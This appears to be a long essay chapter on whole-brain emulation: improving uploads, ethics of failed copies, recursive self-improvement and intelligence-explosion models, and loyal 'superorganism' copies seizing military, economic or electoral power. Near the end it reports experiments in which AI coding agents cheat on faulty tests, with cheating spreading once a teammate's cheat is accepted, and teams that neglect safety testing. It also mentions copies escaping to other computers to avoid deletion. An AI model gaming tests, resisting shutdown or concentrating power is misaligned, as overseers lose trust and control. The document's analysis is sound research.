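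If a link between two uploads had 200 million fibers, each firing twice a second, and each spike took eight bytes to describe, it would carry about 3 gigabytes a second, which a single data-center cable can handle. Matching neurons would be harder, because a neuron that responds to the smell of coffee in one brain has no exact counterpart in another. Two copies of the same upload would be much easier to connect, because each neuron in one has a counterpart in the other, but they would gain less from the link because they know nearly the same things.

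To test a merger, researchers could show each mind half of a puzzle's clues and see whether the pair solved it without speaking. One likely failure is that seizures would spread from one mind to the other, as they can between the two halves of a brain, which is why surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum. A more ordinary failure is that the two people might distract each other all day. If the researchers saved both uploads beforehand, they could undo the merger, but neither person would then remember what they had learned together.

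### Editing a brain nobody understands

Most of these techniques require knowing what to change, but uploading would copy a brain "without necessarily understanding it" (Sandberg, 2013, *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*). Similarly, people who can run a program but know it only as a long list of numbers can't improve it much.

Programmers can make software much faster when they understand what it does. Sotala cites a production-planning benchmark on which computers became 43 million times faster between 1988 and 2003. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for about 43,000. Programmers could find those algorithms because they knew what problem they were solving, whereas nobody has a comparable description of how a lawyer's brain finds a loophole.

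In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes imagines an upload of this opaque kind, which would mostly just break if someone changed random parts of it. He would welcome such an upload because it would be hard to turn into something dangerous, but he doubts that anyone could build one. He thinks scientists will have to work out what the brain's parts are for before they can get a model to run properly. They could then make drastic changes, such as training a new mind with ten times as many cortical neurons and replacing its natural drives with a desire to maximize a company's share price.

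If Hanson is right that uploading is like porting software, uploads could arrive early but would be hard to improve, whereas Byrnes's view implies that they would arrive later and be much easier to improve. Byrnes's examples support his view. Researchers spent decades finding out how certain neurons release oxytocin in synchronized bursts when a baby suckles, even though they knew exactly what behavior they were trying to explain. Other neurons, which help animals learn to avoid foods that made them sick, undergo chemical changes that begin 15 to 30 minutes after a new taste and last up to eight hours. Someone who edited those neurons and watched the upload for only an hour could easily miss any damage.

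People could improve an upload by trial and error, even without understanding how the brain works. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon compared the brain to "spaghetti code", a programmer's term for tangled code. But she said that brains had improved through evolution without anyone understanding them, and that people could also try variations and copy any that worked. Researchers could try 200 different changes, each on a fresh copy of a saved upload, without harming the original, whereas a surgeon can't try 200 different operations on one patient.

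How well blind search works depends on how rare and how small the improvements are. Suppose that one edit in 200 helps, and that it raises scores by half a point. If the scores of identical copies vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting that gain takes about 1,600 copies per edit. If each copy took an hour of tests, trying all 200 edits would cost $12.8 billion to gain half a point. If computing prices halved every two years, the same search would cost about $12.5 million after 20 years, and researchers could reduce that by testing several edits in each copy. Blind search could therefore work eventually, but not on anything like today's hardware.

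Researchers trying to improve an upload would do better to adjust properties that whole classes of neurons share, such as how strongly one cell type responds to dopamine, than to change single synapses, since almost none of those would matter alone. There might be only a few thousand such properties, and neuroscientists already know roughly what some of them do.

Slow effects would be the hardest to detect. An edit might improve an upload's reasoning for a week but make it paranoid after six months. Following one copy for a year would cost $350 million, so researchers could do this only for the few edits that had passed every shorter test. Salamon also warned that edited brains "can become inhuman fast". Fifty edits that each passed a test of reasoning could together leave a mind that no longer cared about anyone, unless researchers also tested for that.

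### What the failed copies would go through

Shulman expects most experimental changes to leave uploads impaired or mentally ill. Restoring the original would not help a copy that is suffering. The search for that half-point gain would involve running 320,000 copies for an hour each, or about 37 years of experience in total, much of it possibly confused or frightened.

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. As BioEdge describes it, his rule is to assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and to treat it accordingly. Pinching an emulated mouse's tail would then be as cruel as pinching a real mouse's. The rule doesn't require anyone to settle whether emulations are conscious. It also errs in the safer direction, because researchers who follow it might waste some effort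 on kindness to a program, but without it they might unknowingly torture thousands of people.

The case for caution is stronger for humans. Bostrom and Shulman argue in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) that sufficiently faithful emulations of human brains would be conscious. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg warns that early human emulations might be brain-damaged, and that their makers would have a duty to care for them. The same duty would presumably extend to a copy deliberately damaged in an experiment.

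Bostrom's *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* includes the principle that it is generally wrong to create a person whose life is expected not to be worth living. A copy might not much mind spending an hour with a slightly worse memory, but large random changes to its emotional circuits could leave it terrified for the whole hour, so the principle would allow some experiments and forbid others. Researchers who followed it would have to start with changes close to those people already tolerate, such as the effects of common drugs, and go further in small steps. They would find improvements more slowly, and might never find some of the largest.

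Researchers could also make the experiments less cruel. Sandberg has suggested giving virtual mice virtual painkillers, Gizmodo reports. Because researchers can read every neuron in an upload, they could have the program stop whenever activity linked to pain or panic rose too high. This check would be least reliable in edited uploads, which need it most, because an edit might change which activity goes with pain.

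Consent is only a partial safeguard. The volunteer can agree to the tests before anyone copies her, and each copy will remember having agreed. Some copies will change their minds once they find out what the edit feels like, so each would need a way to stop the test, though a badly impaired copy might not be able to use it.

Someone then has to decide what to do with the failed copies. Many uploads might accept deletion, but a damaged copy may no longer share the views of the person who volunteered. Sandberg raises the possibility of storing them instead. At $15 to $20 a terabyte, disks for one upload's 3.5 petabytes would cost $50,000 to $70,000. That is somewhat more than the hour of computing the copy had already used, so storage would roughly double the cost of the search, but the copies might be repaired once somebody understood what the edit had done to them.

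## Whether self-improvement would feed on itself

An uploaded scientist who found a way to make uploads slightly more capable could try it on a copy of herself, and that copy might find the next improvement sooner. This is recursive self-improvement, in which a mind's improvements make it better at producing further improvements. Whether the gains would build up or fade away depends on how much each improvement helps in finding the next and how much harder the next is to find.

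### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

The British statistician I. J. Good made the basic argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

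The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, divided the argument into premises so that critics could say which one they reject. He uses "AI" for any artificial system at least as intelligent as an average human, which would include uploads. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

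1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Each premise allows for what he calls defeaters, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate effort to stop the process.

Anyone who thinks uploads are possible has already accepted the first premise. One of Chalmers's arguments for it is that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate.

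The second premise requires an extendible method, which is a way of building minds that people can easily improve so that it produces more intelligent ones. Machine learning is extendible because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Ordinary reproduction is not extendible because, as Chalmers points out, having better sex doesn't produce babies who are geniuses.

He describes brain emulation as "not obviously extendible", because beyond a certain point a more accurate emulation is just a more accurate copy of the same mind. He then makes the stronger claim that it "will not on its own suffice for AI+". The New Atlantis, which covered a talk he gave in 2009, reported the same view without the qualification.

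Chalmers still accepts the second premise, because he expects emulation to help people find an extendible method. Uploads on fast hardware or in large groups could do the research sooner, people might learn how to modify them, and brain models might reveal how thinking works. If he is right, uploads would be a step toward greater intelligence, but reaching it would require another method.

The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If this thesis is false, the gains could shrink quickly. Suppose the first improvement raises ability by 10 percent, the next by 5 percent, the next by 2.5 percent, and so on. Even infinitely many improvements would raise ability by only about 21 percent in total. Chalmers thinks diminishing returns are the most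 serious structural obstacle, but he doubts they would be this severe, because small differences in design ability among people seem to lead to large differences in what they build.

He considers a lack of motivation more likely to stop the process. This seems especially plausible for uploads, because a person who has just become the most capable mind in the world may not want to create her replacement.

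### Cheaper uploads and better minds

Uploads could speed up their own development in two ways. They could make emulation cheaper, so that the same money runs more uploads, who then look for further savings. Or they could make minds better, so that each upload is more likely to find the next improvement. The table shows which techniques would contribute to each feedback loop.

| Technique | Loop | Where it would stop |
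| --- | --- | --- |
| Storing synapses more compactly | cheaper uploads | when each synapse takes up as little memory as possible |
| Better chips | cheaper uploads | at about 207 times the H100's energy efficiency, for conventional chips |
| Distillation into a smaller network | cheaper uploads | when the network no longer acts like the person |
| Training many copies and keeping the best | better minds | when training can't change the brain much further |
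| Simulated drugs and edits | better minds | when the remaining gains are too small to detect |
| Extra neurons and links between minds | better minds | when the brain can't learn to use them |

The software savings in the first loop would run out fairly soon. Even if engineers could record the strength and destination of each of 170 trillion synapses in a single byte, one upload would still fill the memory of about 2,100 H100s. That is roughly a tenth of the central estimate of 20,000, so the number of uploads could double only about three times. Further growth would then depend on better chips, more chips or distillation.

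The second loop has no such obvious limit, but it would be harder to start because training and testing so many copies would be extremely expensive at today's prices. The first loop could help by making copies cheaper. If the cost of an upload fell by 90 percent, the same budget could test ten times as many edits.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes a similar distinction for designed AI. In its model, better technology lets each unit of computing do more research and reduces the share of research tasks that only humans can do. An upload of a researcher could do nearly all of those tasks from the start, except the ones that need hands. Uploads would therefore get most of the second benefit at once. Further gains would have to come from uploads running on less computing or becoming better than the people they came from.

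### When each doubling comes sooner

The research production function from the section on science gives a condition for acceleration. In that formula, λ measures the returns to adding research effort, and d measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose now that A stands for the ability of all uploads together, and that research effort rises in proportion to it. The formula then simplifies to

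growth of ability = c × A^(λ − d)

Each doubling of ability takes 2^(d − λ) times as long as the one before, so growth speeds up if λ is greater than d and slows down if it is smaller. With λ at 0.75 and d at 0.60, each doubling takes about 10 percent less time than the last. If the two values are swapped, each takes about 11 percent more. The table assumes that the first doubling takes two years.

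| | λ = 0.75, d = 0.60 | λ = d | λ = 0.60, d = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second doubling | 1.8 years | 2 years | 2.2 years |
| Tenth doubling | 9 months | 2 years | 5 years |
| Twentieth doubling | 3 months | 2 years | 14 years |
| First ten doublings together | 13 years | 20 years | 33 years |

In the first case, even infinitely many doublings would take only about 20 years. That can't happen, so the formula must stop applying before then. The two cases are also hard to tell apart early on, because the first three doublings take 5.4 years in the first and 6.7 in the second, and a few good or bad years of research could easily hide that difference.

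Yudkowsky described a more extreme case in 1996, which Chalmers quotes. If computing speed doubles after every two years of work, and the workers are AIs running on those computers, the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. This case sets λ to 1 and d to 0 in the formula, so it assumes ideas never get harder to find. Yudkowsky later marked the article as obsolete.

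Estimates of d differ greatly between fields. The estimate for chips was 0.2 when λ is 1, which would make each doubling take 43 percent less time than the last. The estimate for the American economy was 3.1, which would make each doubling take more than four times as long as the last. The loop that makes uploads cheaper depends heavily on chips, so on these figures it looks promising. Nobody has estimated d for improving a human mind.

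The loop would also start slowly, because people would do most of the research at first. If 1,000 uploads joined 100,000 people working on chips and brain models, research effort would rise by only 1 percent. When uploads became half as expensive and their number doubled, effort would rise by about another 1 percent. The uploads would outnumber the people after 6.6 doublings, or about 13 years if each doubling took two years. Until then, progress would continue at roughly its usual pace, whatever the values of λ and d.

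### Fixed hardware

In 2025 several researchers asked whether designed AI could accelerate by improving only its software, on a fixed stock of chips, which they call a software intelligence explosion. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that this was plausible because past research had improved AI software fast enough to suggest that λ might exceed d. A follow-up that Davidson co-wrote, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, also considers how far software is from its limits. It estimates a chance of about 60 percent that the explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about 20 percent that it would fit more than ten years into one.

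The main objection is that AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests need chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how this changes the condition for acceleration when the amount of hardware is fixed:

- If researchers can easily make up for a lack of computing, for example by designing better experiments, λ has to be greater than d, as before.
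- In an intermediate case, λ counts only in proportion to the weight of labor in research. If labor and computing matter equally, half of λ has to be greater than d.
- If researchers can't make up for a lack of computing, d has to be below zero, which means that ideas must get easier to find.

If λ is 0.75 and d is 0.60, progress accelerates in the first case. In the second, half of λ is 0.375, which is less than d, so each doubling takes 17 percent longer than the last. In the third, extra researchers soon can't contribute until more chips are available.

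To find out which case is realistic, Whitfill and Wu looked at how four AI companies divided their spending between staff and computing from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 when more of one input can easily make up for less of the other. One version of their model gave 2.58, which favors an explosion. The other, which accounted for experiments having to grow along with the best AI models, gave about zero, which practically rules one out. The data can't settle the matter, because there were only 27 data points and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training.

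The answer may well differ between the two loops. Someone who wants to make emulation cheaper can test a new way of storing synapses on a fly's brain or a small patch of cortex, so clever researchers could learn a lot with few chips. But someone who wants to make an uploaded lawyer better at law has to test the change on a whole uploaded lawyer, which needs as many chips as an uploaded researcher does. If the mind had ten times as many neurons, each experiment would also need about ten times as much computing power, much as experiments on larger AI models do in Whitfill and Wu's second version. The search for better minds is therefore more likely than the search for cheaper ones to run short of hardware.

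*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists other possible bottlenecks for designed AI, including human labor and the computing needed to train new models. Uploads would largely avoid the training bottleneck, because a scanned brain is already trained.

### Slow experiments

Waiting for physical work limits how quickly ability can double. Suppose the first doubling takes 24 months, of which the researchers spend 18 thinking and 6 waiting for factories to make test chips. If the thinking takes 10 percent less time with each doubling but the waiting stays the same, the tenth doubling takes about 13 months and the twentieth about 8.5. No doubling takes less than six months, so ability never becomes infinite. It would still eventually come to nearly quadruple every year, which is much faster than chips improve now.

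Faster hardware would speed up experiments on uploads more than experiments on cells, because it speeds up the test subject as well as the researcher. Checking whether an edit causes paranoia after six months would take about five weeks if the edited copy ran at five times human speed. The cost would fall much less than the time, because the copy would still have to live through all six months.

### One project or the whole economy

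Yudkowsky and Hanson debated how sudden this process would be on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008. Yudkowsky expected that one project could build an AI that rewrote its own design and overtook the rest of the world in weeks or even hours. He compared this to Enrico Fermi's first nuclear reactor, built in 1942. As long as each neutron released slightly less than one new neutron on average, any reaction died out. Once the average rose slightly above one, the reaction doubled every few minutes. Yudkowsky also pointed out that only humans have been to the Moon, although their brains are only a few times larger than those of chimpanzees and have a similar design.

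Hanson thought that progress usually comes from many small innovations by different people, who trade them or copy each other's, so a project that tried to do everything itself would fall behind those that traded. His example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In the 1960s Engelbart's team built computer tools partly to help itself build better ones, but it never pulled far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky replied that the tools didn't improve the brains of the people who used them, so the feedback was weak.

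They disagree partly about λ and d and partly about how much a single group can do alone. Even if the world's research accelerated, a project would pull far ahead only if its discoveries helped it much more than they helped its rivals.

Hanson's view fits early uploads better. They would depend on chip factories, microscopes and power plants that no single laboratory could replace, and they couldn't redesign their own brains because nobody would understand how those brains worked. Improvements might also spread quickly, since anyone who bought or stole one improved copy would have all of its improvements. Yudkowsky's view would become more plausible if one group learned how brains work and kept the knowledge secret. That group could then design changes that nobody else knew how to make, and apply them to all its uploads within a day.

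### What happened at Anthropic

Designed AI now provides some evidence of how strong this kind of feedback can be. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent staff to the AI company Anthropic for 11 weeks in 2026. They examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

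METR based the public part of this estimate on an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the redacted evidence included the analysis of bottlenecks.

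Doubling the rate of progress probably requires much more than doubling research effort. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses METR's figure to estimate how much research labor has increased. Models improve through better software and more training compute, so if only software progress sped up, it must have sped up by a factor of two to three. Software research needs both labor and experiments. If they matter about equally, labor must have risen by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra puts the current increase at around tenfold. Anthropic's staff estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive.

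If Cotra is right, researchers who work ten times as fast make progress only twice as fast, and uploads running at five times human speed would presumably also speed up progress by much less than five times.

Tadepalli (2026) thinks METR gives AI too much of the credit for the acceleration in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. More productive researchers have more ideas to test, so Anthropic would have had a strong reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling progress then takes 3.5 times as much labor if research compute stays fixed, but only twice as much if research compute also doubles. Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once the extra compute is included. This doesn't contradict METR's finding about training compute, because the chips used to test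 ideas are a separate input from those used to train the final model.

The difference affects how likely an explosion is. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback into three steps: better models do more research labor, more labor adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He found the first step much stronger than he had expected and the third a little stronger. On the second, he argued that progress had doubled through extra labor alone, and that this rules out the view that a shortage of computing makes extra labor nearly useless. Tadepalli's argument, published two weeks later, weakens that inference, because research computing may have grown too. Davidson thought computing could become a bottleneck later, and that an explosion "could go either way".

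He also expects that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast, even if it never accelerated further. Uploads could similarly triple a laboratory's rate of progress, and it would stay at that faster rate even if ideas then became harder to find as quickly as the uploads improved.

### Why a brain may improve more slowly than trained software

The acceleration at Anthropic is only a rough guide to how fast uploads could improve themselves, and it is probably too optimistic. Brains and trained AI models are both opaque, so opacity is not the reason. Nobody can read a large language model's billions of numbers and say what each one does.

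AI developers have the procedure that produced their model, which is the important difference from uploading. If they find a better learning algorithm or better data, they can train a new model from scratch without understanding the old one. A small improvement to the procedure helps every later model. Whitfill and Wu mention that Google DeepMind used an AI system, AlphaEvolve, to find algorithms that cut a language model's training time by 1 percent. Uploading has no equivalent step, because a scan copies a finished brain but not the growth and learning that made it. In Chalmers's terms, only training, of the two, is an extendible method.

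The closest equivalent would be to grow a new mind from a model of an infant's brain, with changes to its genes or learning rules. Twenty years of experience at $350 million a year would cost $7 billion, and would take four years even at five times human speed. If an attempt failed, a child would still have lived through it. Researchers would also need to model how a brain grows, which is a much larger task than copying an adult one.

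Researchers who can't grow new brains have to edit existing ones, and if brains are as tangled as Salamon suggests, these edits may interfere with each other. An edit that helps memory could undo an earlier one that helped attention, so researchers would have to retest the old improvements each time they added a new one. If each new edit had to be checked against every previous one, the hundredth would need 99 checks. Progress would then take more and more work even if good ideas were just as easy to find, which has the same effect as a higher d.

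Uploads might escape these limits by learning enough about how the brain works to improve its design deliberately. The same knowledge would also help them build minds that weren't copies of anyone. Salamon expects uploaded researchers to develop such minds faster than human researchers could, so the second loop might end with uploads designing a different kind of mind to improve in their place.

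## Groups of copies and the balance of power

Someone who makes a thousand copies of herself gets colleagues who remember the same childhood and, at first, want the same things. In his 2010 paper on uploads, Shulman used the term "superorganism" for a group of related uploads whose members would accept deletion for the group's aims. He expected competition to favor these groups, which could make them powerful in business, politics and war.

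Some people might need little persuading to join such a group. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third thought the person would survive, and slightly fewer thought the person would die. The survey didn't ask about copies that exist side by side, but someone who sees every copy as herself might not mind the deletion of one. Others might see deletion as death and accept it anyway. Shulman suggests that a soldier who would die for her country once might do so a hundred million times if another copy could carry on with her life.

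### Why superorganisms might win in the market

Starting every task from the best saved state, or keeping only the best of many trained copies, means deleting all the others. Uploads who valued their own survival would resist this, but a superorganism's members would accept it.

The group could also rely on its members' loyalty. It could test one upload with psychological exams, staged temptations and direct readings of the brain model, then copy that upload as often as it liked. Experience might gradually change what the copies wanted, so before a copy changed much, the group would replace it with a fresh copy of the tested original.

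Loyal members would make trade secrets easier to keep. If a group spent $10 billion developing a much better accountant and she copied herself freely, accountants' wages would fall to the cost of hardware and the group would never recover its money. A software company would go to court to stop unlicensed copying, but Shulman thinks piracy would be far more tempting with uploads, because businesses spend much more on labor than on software. The members of a superorganism could keep to an agreed number of copies and charge a high price for their work.

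These advantages would matter most once copying had pushed wages down to about the cost of hardware. Suppose each upload earns $900 a year and spends it all on the hardware it runs on. A superorganism that gets 20 percent more work from the same hardware can pay up to $1,080 for that hardware. When the price rises above $900, uploads who live on their wages have to adopt the same methods or stop running. Shulman concludes that superorganisms could come to make up most of the upload population in an unregulated market.

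A government could forbid this, but its country might fall behind one that allowed it. Shulman assumed that economies might double every few weeks, so a small advantage could quickly make one country dominant. If output doubled every 18 months, as in Hanson's growth model, other countries would have years to respond.

### Armies and police made of copies

Shulman expects that a government could staff its army, police and civil service with copies of a few trusted uploads. Suppose 1 percent of an officer's copies turn disloyal each year. Out of a million copies left running for ten years, about 96,000 would turn. If the government replaced them all with fresh copies every week, about 190 would turn before each replacement.

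He imagines as many as one such copy for each of the other residents, which would allow extremely detailed surveillance. At $350 million a year per upload, no country could afford this. A government willing to spend $1,000 a year per resident could afford it once the cost fell by a factor of 350,000, which would take about 37 years if the cost halved every two years. But a police state doesn't need that many officers. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had roughly one full-time employee for every 180 residents, and uploads could match that ratio on the same budget after about 22 years.

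A government could use such a force to ban biological weapons or protect a democratic constitution, but also to make a dictatorship permanent. Dictatorships can end when the dictator dies or when soldiers change sides, as Romania's army did in December 1989. Uploaded rulers wouldn't age, and an army of loyal copies would never have time to turn against them.

Uniformity is also a weakness, because any argument, bribe or software flaw that turned one copy would probably work on all of them. An enemy who stole a single soldier could experiment on it in secret until something worked, then use the same method on the whole army at once.

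### A war that kills 90 percent of the winners

Shulman imagines a war between a country of superorganisms and a country of self-interested uploads. Either could destroy the other in a surprise attack, but retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's population. The self-interested uploads wouldn't attack, because each would face a 90 percent chance of death. For the superorganisms, the loss would be no worse than the routine deletion of copies on an ordinary day, and they could use the spoils of war to build new hardware and fill it with new copies. Nuclear deterrence relies on leaders fearing losses like these, so it might not work against a superorganism.

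The example leaves out other countries. An attacker that lost 90 percent of its uploads would probably lose most of its data centers too. Replacing them would take 3.3 doublings, or about three months if its hardware doubled every month and almost seven years if it doubled every two years. Until it recovered, a neutral country that had started at the same size would be up to ten times as strong.

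Backups would also narrow the gap between how much self-interested uploads and superorganisms fear war. A self-interested upload with a recent backup in a neutral country might lose only a few weeks of memories, so it would fear the war less than Shulman assumes. A superorganism without distant backups would have good reason to fear it. Scientific American points out that if uploads crowded into a few cities, as Hanson expects, a few big bombs could kill the entire population.

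### Inspectors who forget what they saw

The same loyal copies might make peace easier to keep. Countries that distrust each other need inspections to enforce an arms treaty, but they may refuse to let foreigners into military sites for fear of spying. Shulman proposes inspections by joint teams of uploads from each side's ruling group. A program whose code anyone can read would protect the team from tampering. Each member could independently warn the outside world of a violation, but only in short public messages, which would leave little room for secret codes. Afterwards the team would return to the state saved before the inspection, so no member would remember any military secrets.

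This would be hard in practice. If the team ran on computers in the country it was inspecting, the program would have to protect the team from people with physical access to the machines. Inspectors who had forgotten the evidence also couldn't answer a government that denied the charge. The treaty would have to specify what happens after a warning, such as a visit by a second team.

Shulman thinks that many superorganisms could join such agreements and eventually form a singleton, a single highest authority for the whole world. They would have a strong reason to want one. Suppose an edit made uploads more productive but sometimes drove them insane. A group that refused it might no longer earn enough to survive, so all the groups could refuse it only if a rule bound everyone.

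Bostrom describes a more violent way to reach a similar result. If mind scanning allowed uploads to prove that they had permanently joined an alliance, rival coalitions might bargain for members at the start of a war, and the winners would then never turn on each other. He would prefer to create a singleton without a war.

Shulman advises carefully choosing and testing the first uploads for their character, because later superorganisms might consist of copies of these uploads, and a singleton with bad values might be permanent.

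### Hanson's reply

Hanson's *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011) argues that shared values are harder to achieve and less useful than Shulman thinks. A central point is that two people can want exactly the same thing and still get in each other's way. Hanson also notes that the parts of one brain share values more closely than the members of a species do, and a firm's employees more closely than a nation's citizens. He takes this as evidence that shared values are hard to achieve on a large scale. The pattern is weaker evidence about uploads, because copying one person could produce a large group that starts with the same values.

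His objection to resetting copies is stronger. Suppose one copy of an engineer spends a year designing bridges and another spends it designing engines. There may be no known way to merge what they learned into one mind. If the group keeps only one version, it has to give up the other's experience or settle for a generalist who is worse at each job than the specialist. If resets raised output by 20 percent, but letting specialists keep their memories raised it by 30 percent, uploads who were never reset would outcompete those who were.

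A superorganism could save a separate version of each specialist, and Shulman suggests saving copies again after they learn something. But the group would then have to check each new version's loyalty, and Hanson expects that finding and removing differences in values could be expensive. He also doubts that a mind's values are easy to separate from the rest of it. Evolution and culture have already shaped people to work in loyal teams, so making them much more loyal might weaken something else about them, such as their mental agility.

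Hanson thinks property, contracts and trade could achieve most of the gains without any special loyalty among copies. Before an upload is copied, it can agree that the copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay to run. The economy would need property rights anyway, to stop one person's copies from robbing or enslaving another's, and applying the same rules within a family of copies would cost little more. Hanson accepts that copies with the same training would coordinate somewhat better than strangers do, so he expects organizations to become somewhat larger, but he sees no reason to think they would take over the world.

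Copies might not keep such contracts willingly. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of Hanson's book, describes the expectation that copies will accept their own end as a huge potential source of conflict. In most workplaces a copy's refusal wouldn't matter, because an employer that controls the hardware can stop the program, but it would if the copy controlled weapons or could escape to another computer.

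A commenter on Hanson's post noted that a superorganism needs members who put the group's needs above their own lives. Copies who all believed that the individual comes first would share the same values but still refuse deletion.

Hanson is more convincing about business than about war. A court can enforce a contract between two firms, but no court can reliably stop a powerful country from attacking. Bostrom also warns that a strong enough group could seize property in a coup or change the law in its favor. Loyalty would be most valuable in these cases, so superorganisms may appear in armies and secret services before they appear in accounting firms. Nobody knows how much a copy can learn before its loyalty becomes doubtful, which is the main limit on how large superorganisms could grow.

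### Evidence from teams of AI agents

Experiments with AI agents support Hanson's point that identical minds can work together badly. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a program that detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some agents worked alone and others in teams of nine running on one model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' programs had an average detection rate 59 percentage points lower than those built by single agents. Agents in teams tested the whole program less often and left problems to others, but adding both a designated safety lead and a written safety specification closed the gap. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating. With one of the models tested, agents cheated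 7 percent of the time when alone and 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When agents who had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem, 70 percent cheated, compared with 32 percent of those who hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent, which suggests that resets could stop some bad habits from spreading.

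Uploads might behave differently, because these agents had no special loyalty to their teams and language models readily imitate the examples in front of them. The results also varied a lot: Mythos Preview's teams did only 3 points worse than single agents on another task, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models. Vaid used only programming problems and planted the first cheat in most experiments. Neither study can show how well copies of one carefully chosen person would work together.

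### Elections when voters can copy themselves

A superorganism might be able to take power in a democracy without an army, through the votes of its copies. *Ideas wanted*, a forum post from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, raises the question of what "one person, one vote" could mean when one person can become many.

Suppose 10 million people vote and a candidate has 49 percent support. About 200,000 extra votes would be enough to win. If an upload cost $40,000 an hour to run, running that many copies for an hour each would cost $8 billion, and the shortage of chips would force them to take turns. If an upload cost $900 a year to run, the total would be about $20,000.

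Requiring copies to run for a year before they could vote would raise the candidate's cost to $180 million, which is still not much for control of a country. A commenter on *Ideas wanted* argued that giving every copy a vote would force governments to restrict copying severely, and that the alternative was a huge majority of copies who couldn't vote.

Governments could instead divide a person's vote among their copies, so that copying created no new votes. This could leave uploads with almost no say. In the earlier example of 10 billion humans and 9.99 trillion uploads, humans would have 0.1 percent of the votes if everyone had one vote. But if all the uploads came from 1,000 people and each person's copies shared one vote, the uploads would have 1,000 votes against the humans' 10 billion. A parliament with one chamber for humans and another for uploads could stop either group from ruling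 the other, but it would still need a way to divide votes among the uploads.

Even a fair share of the vote might not protect uploads. A commenter on *A world of competing human emulations*, a 2025 forum post, argued that modern democracies are stable partly because people could rise up against their government. Uploads on private servers couldn't rebel, and their owners might abuse them without anyone noticing. The commenter expected governments to gradually stop defending people who had no power to resist.

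### Stealing uploads and the computers they run on

To steal an upload, a thief would have to copy about 3.5 petabytes of data. Over a connection that carries 10 billion bits a second, this would take about a month, so someone monitoring the traffic should notice. The thief would also need tens of thousands of chips to run the copy at human speed. Both obstacles would shrink as hardware improved and engineers found more compact ways to store a brain.

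A stolen copy of a person could be very valuable. A country that stole a copy of a foreign diplomat could try out a hundred offers on it and learn the lowest one she would accept. A company could steal a copy of a rival's best engineer and learn all the trade secrets she knows. A loyal member of a superorganism might refuse to help, but the thief could restart it as many times as it took to find a lie it believed. A superorganism would therefore still need locks and police, even if all its members were loyal.

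The greater danger may be theft of computing power. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that uploads would be comparatively safe if owners could protect their computers, but could destabilize world politics if computing time were easy to steal. A group that could break into data centers could increase its population without paying for hardware. It could use each stolen data center to run more copies of its hackers and attack the next one, and the uploads who had been running there would lose their place to live.

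Computer security also affects whether scientists should publish their methods. Eckersley and Sandberg think openness would make uploads safer if the computers running them were secure, and might make them more dangerous if not. They lean toward open research and free software because they see some reason to think good security is possible. Openness would also make it harder for one country to gain a long lead in secret.

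### Arms races and decisions too fast for humans

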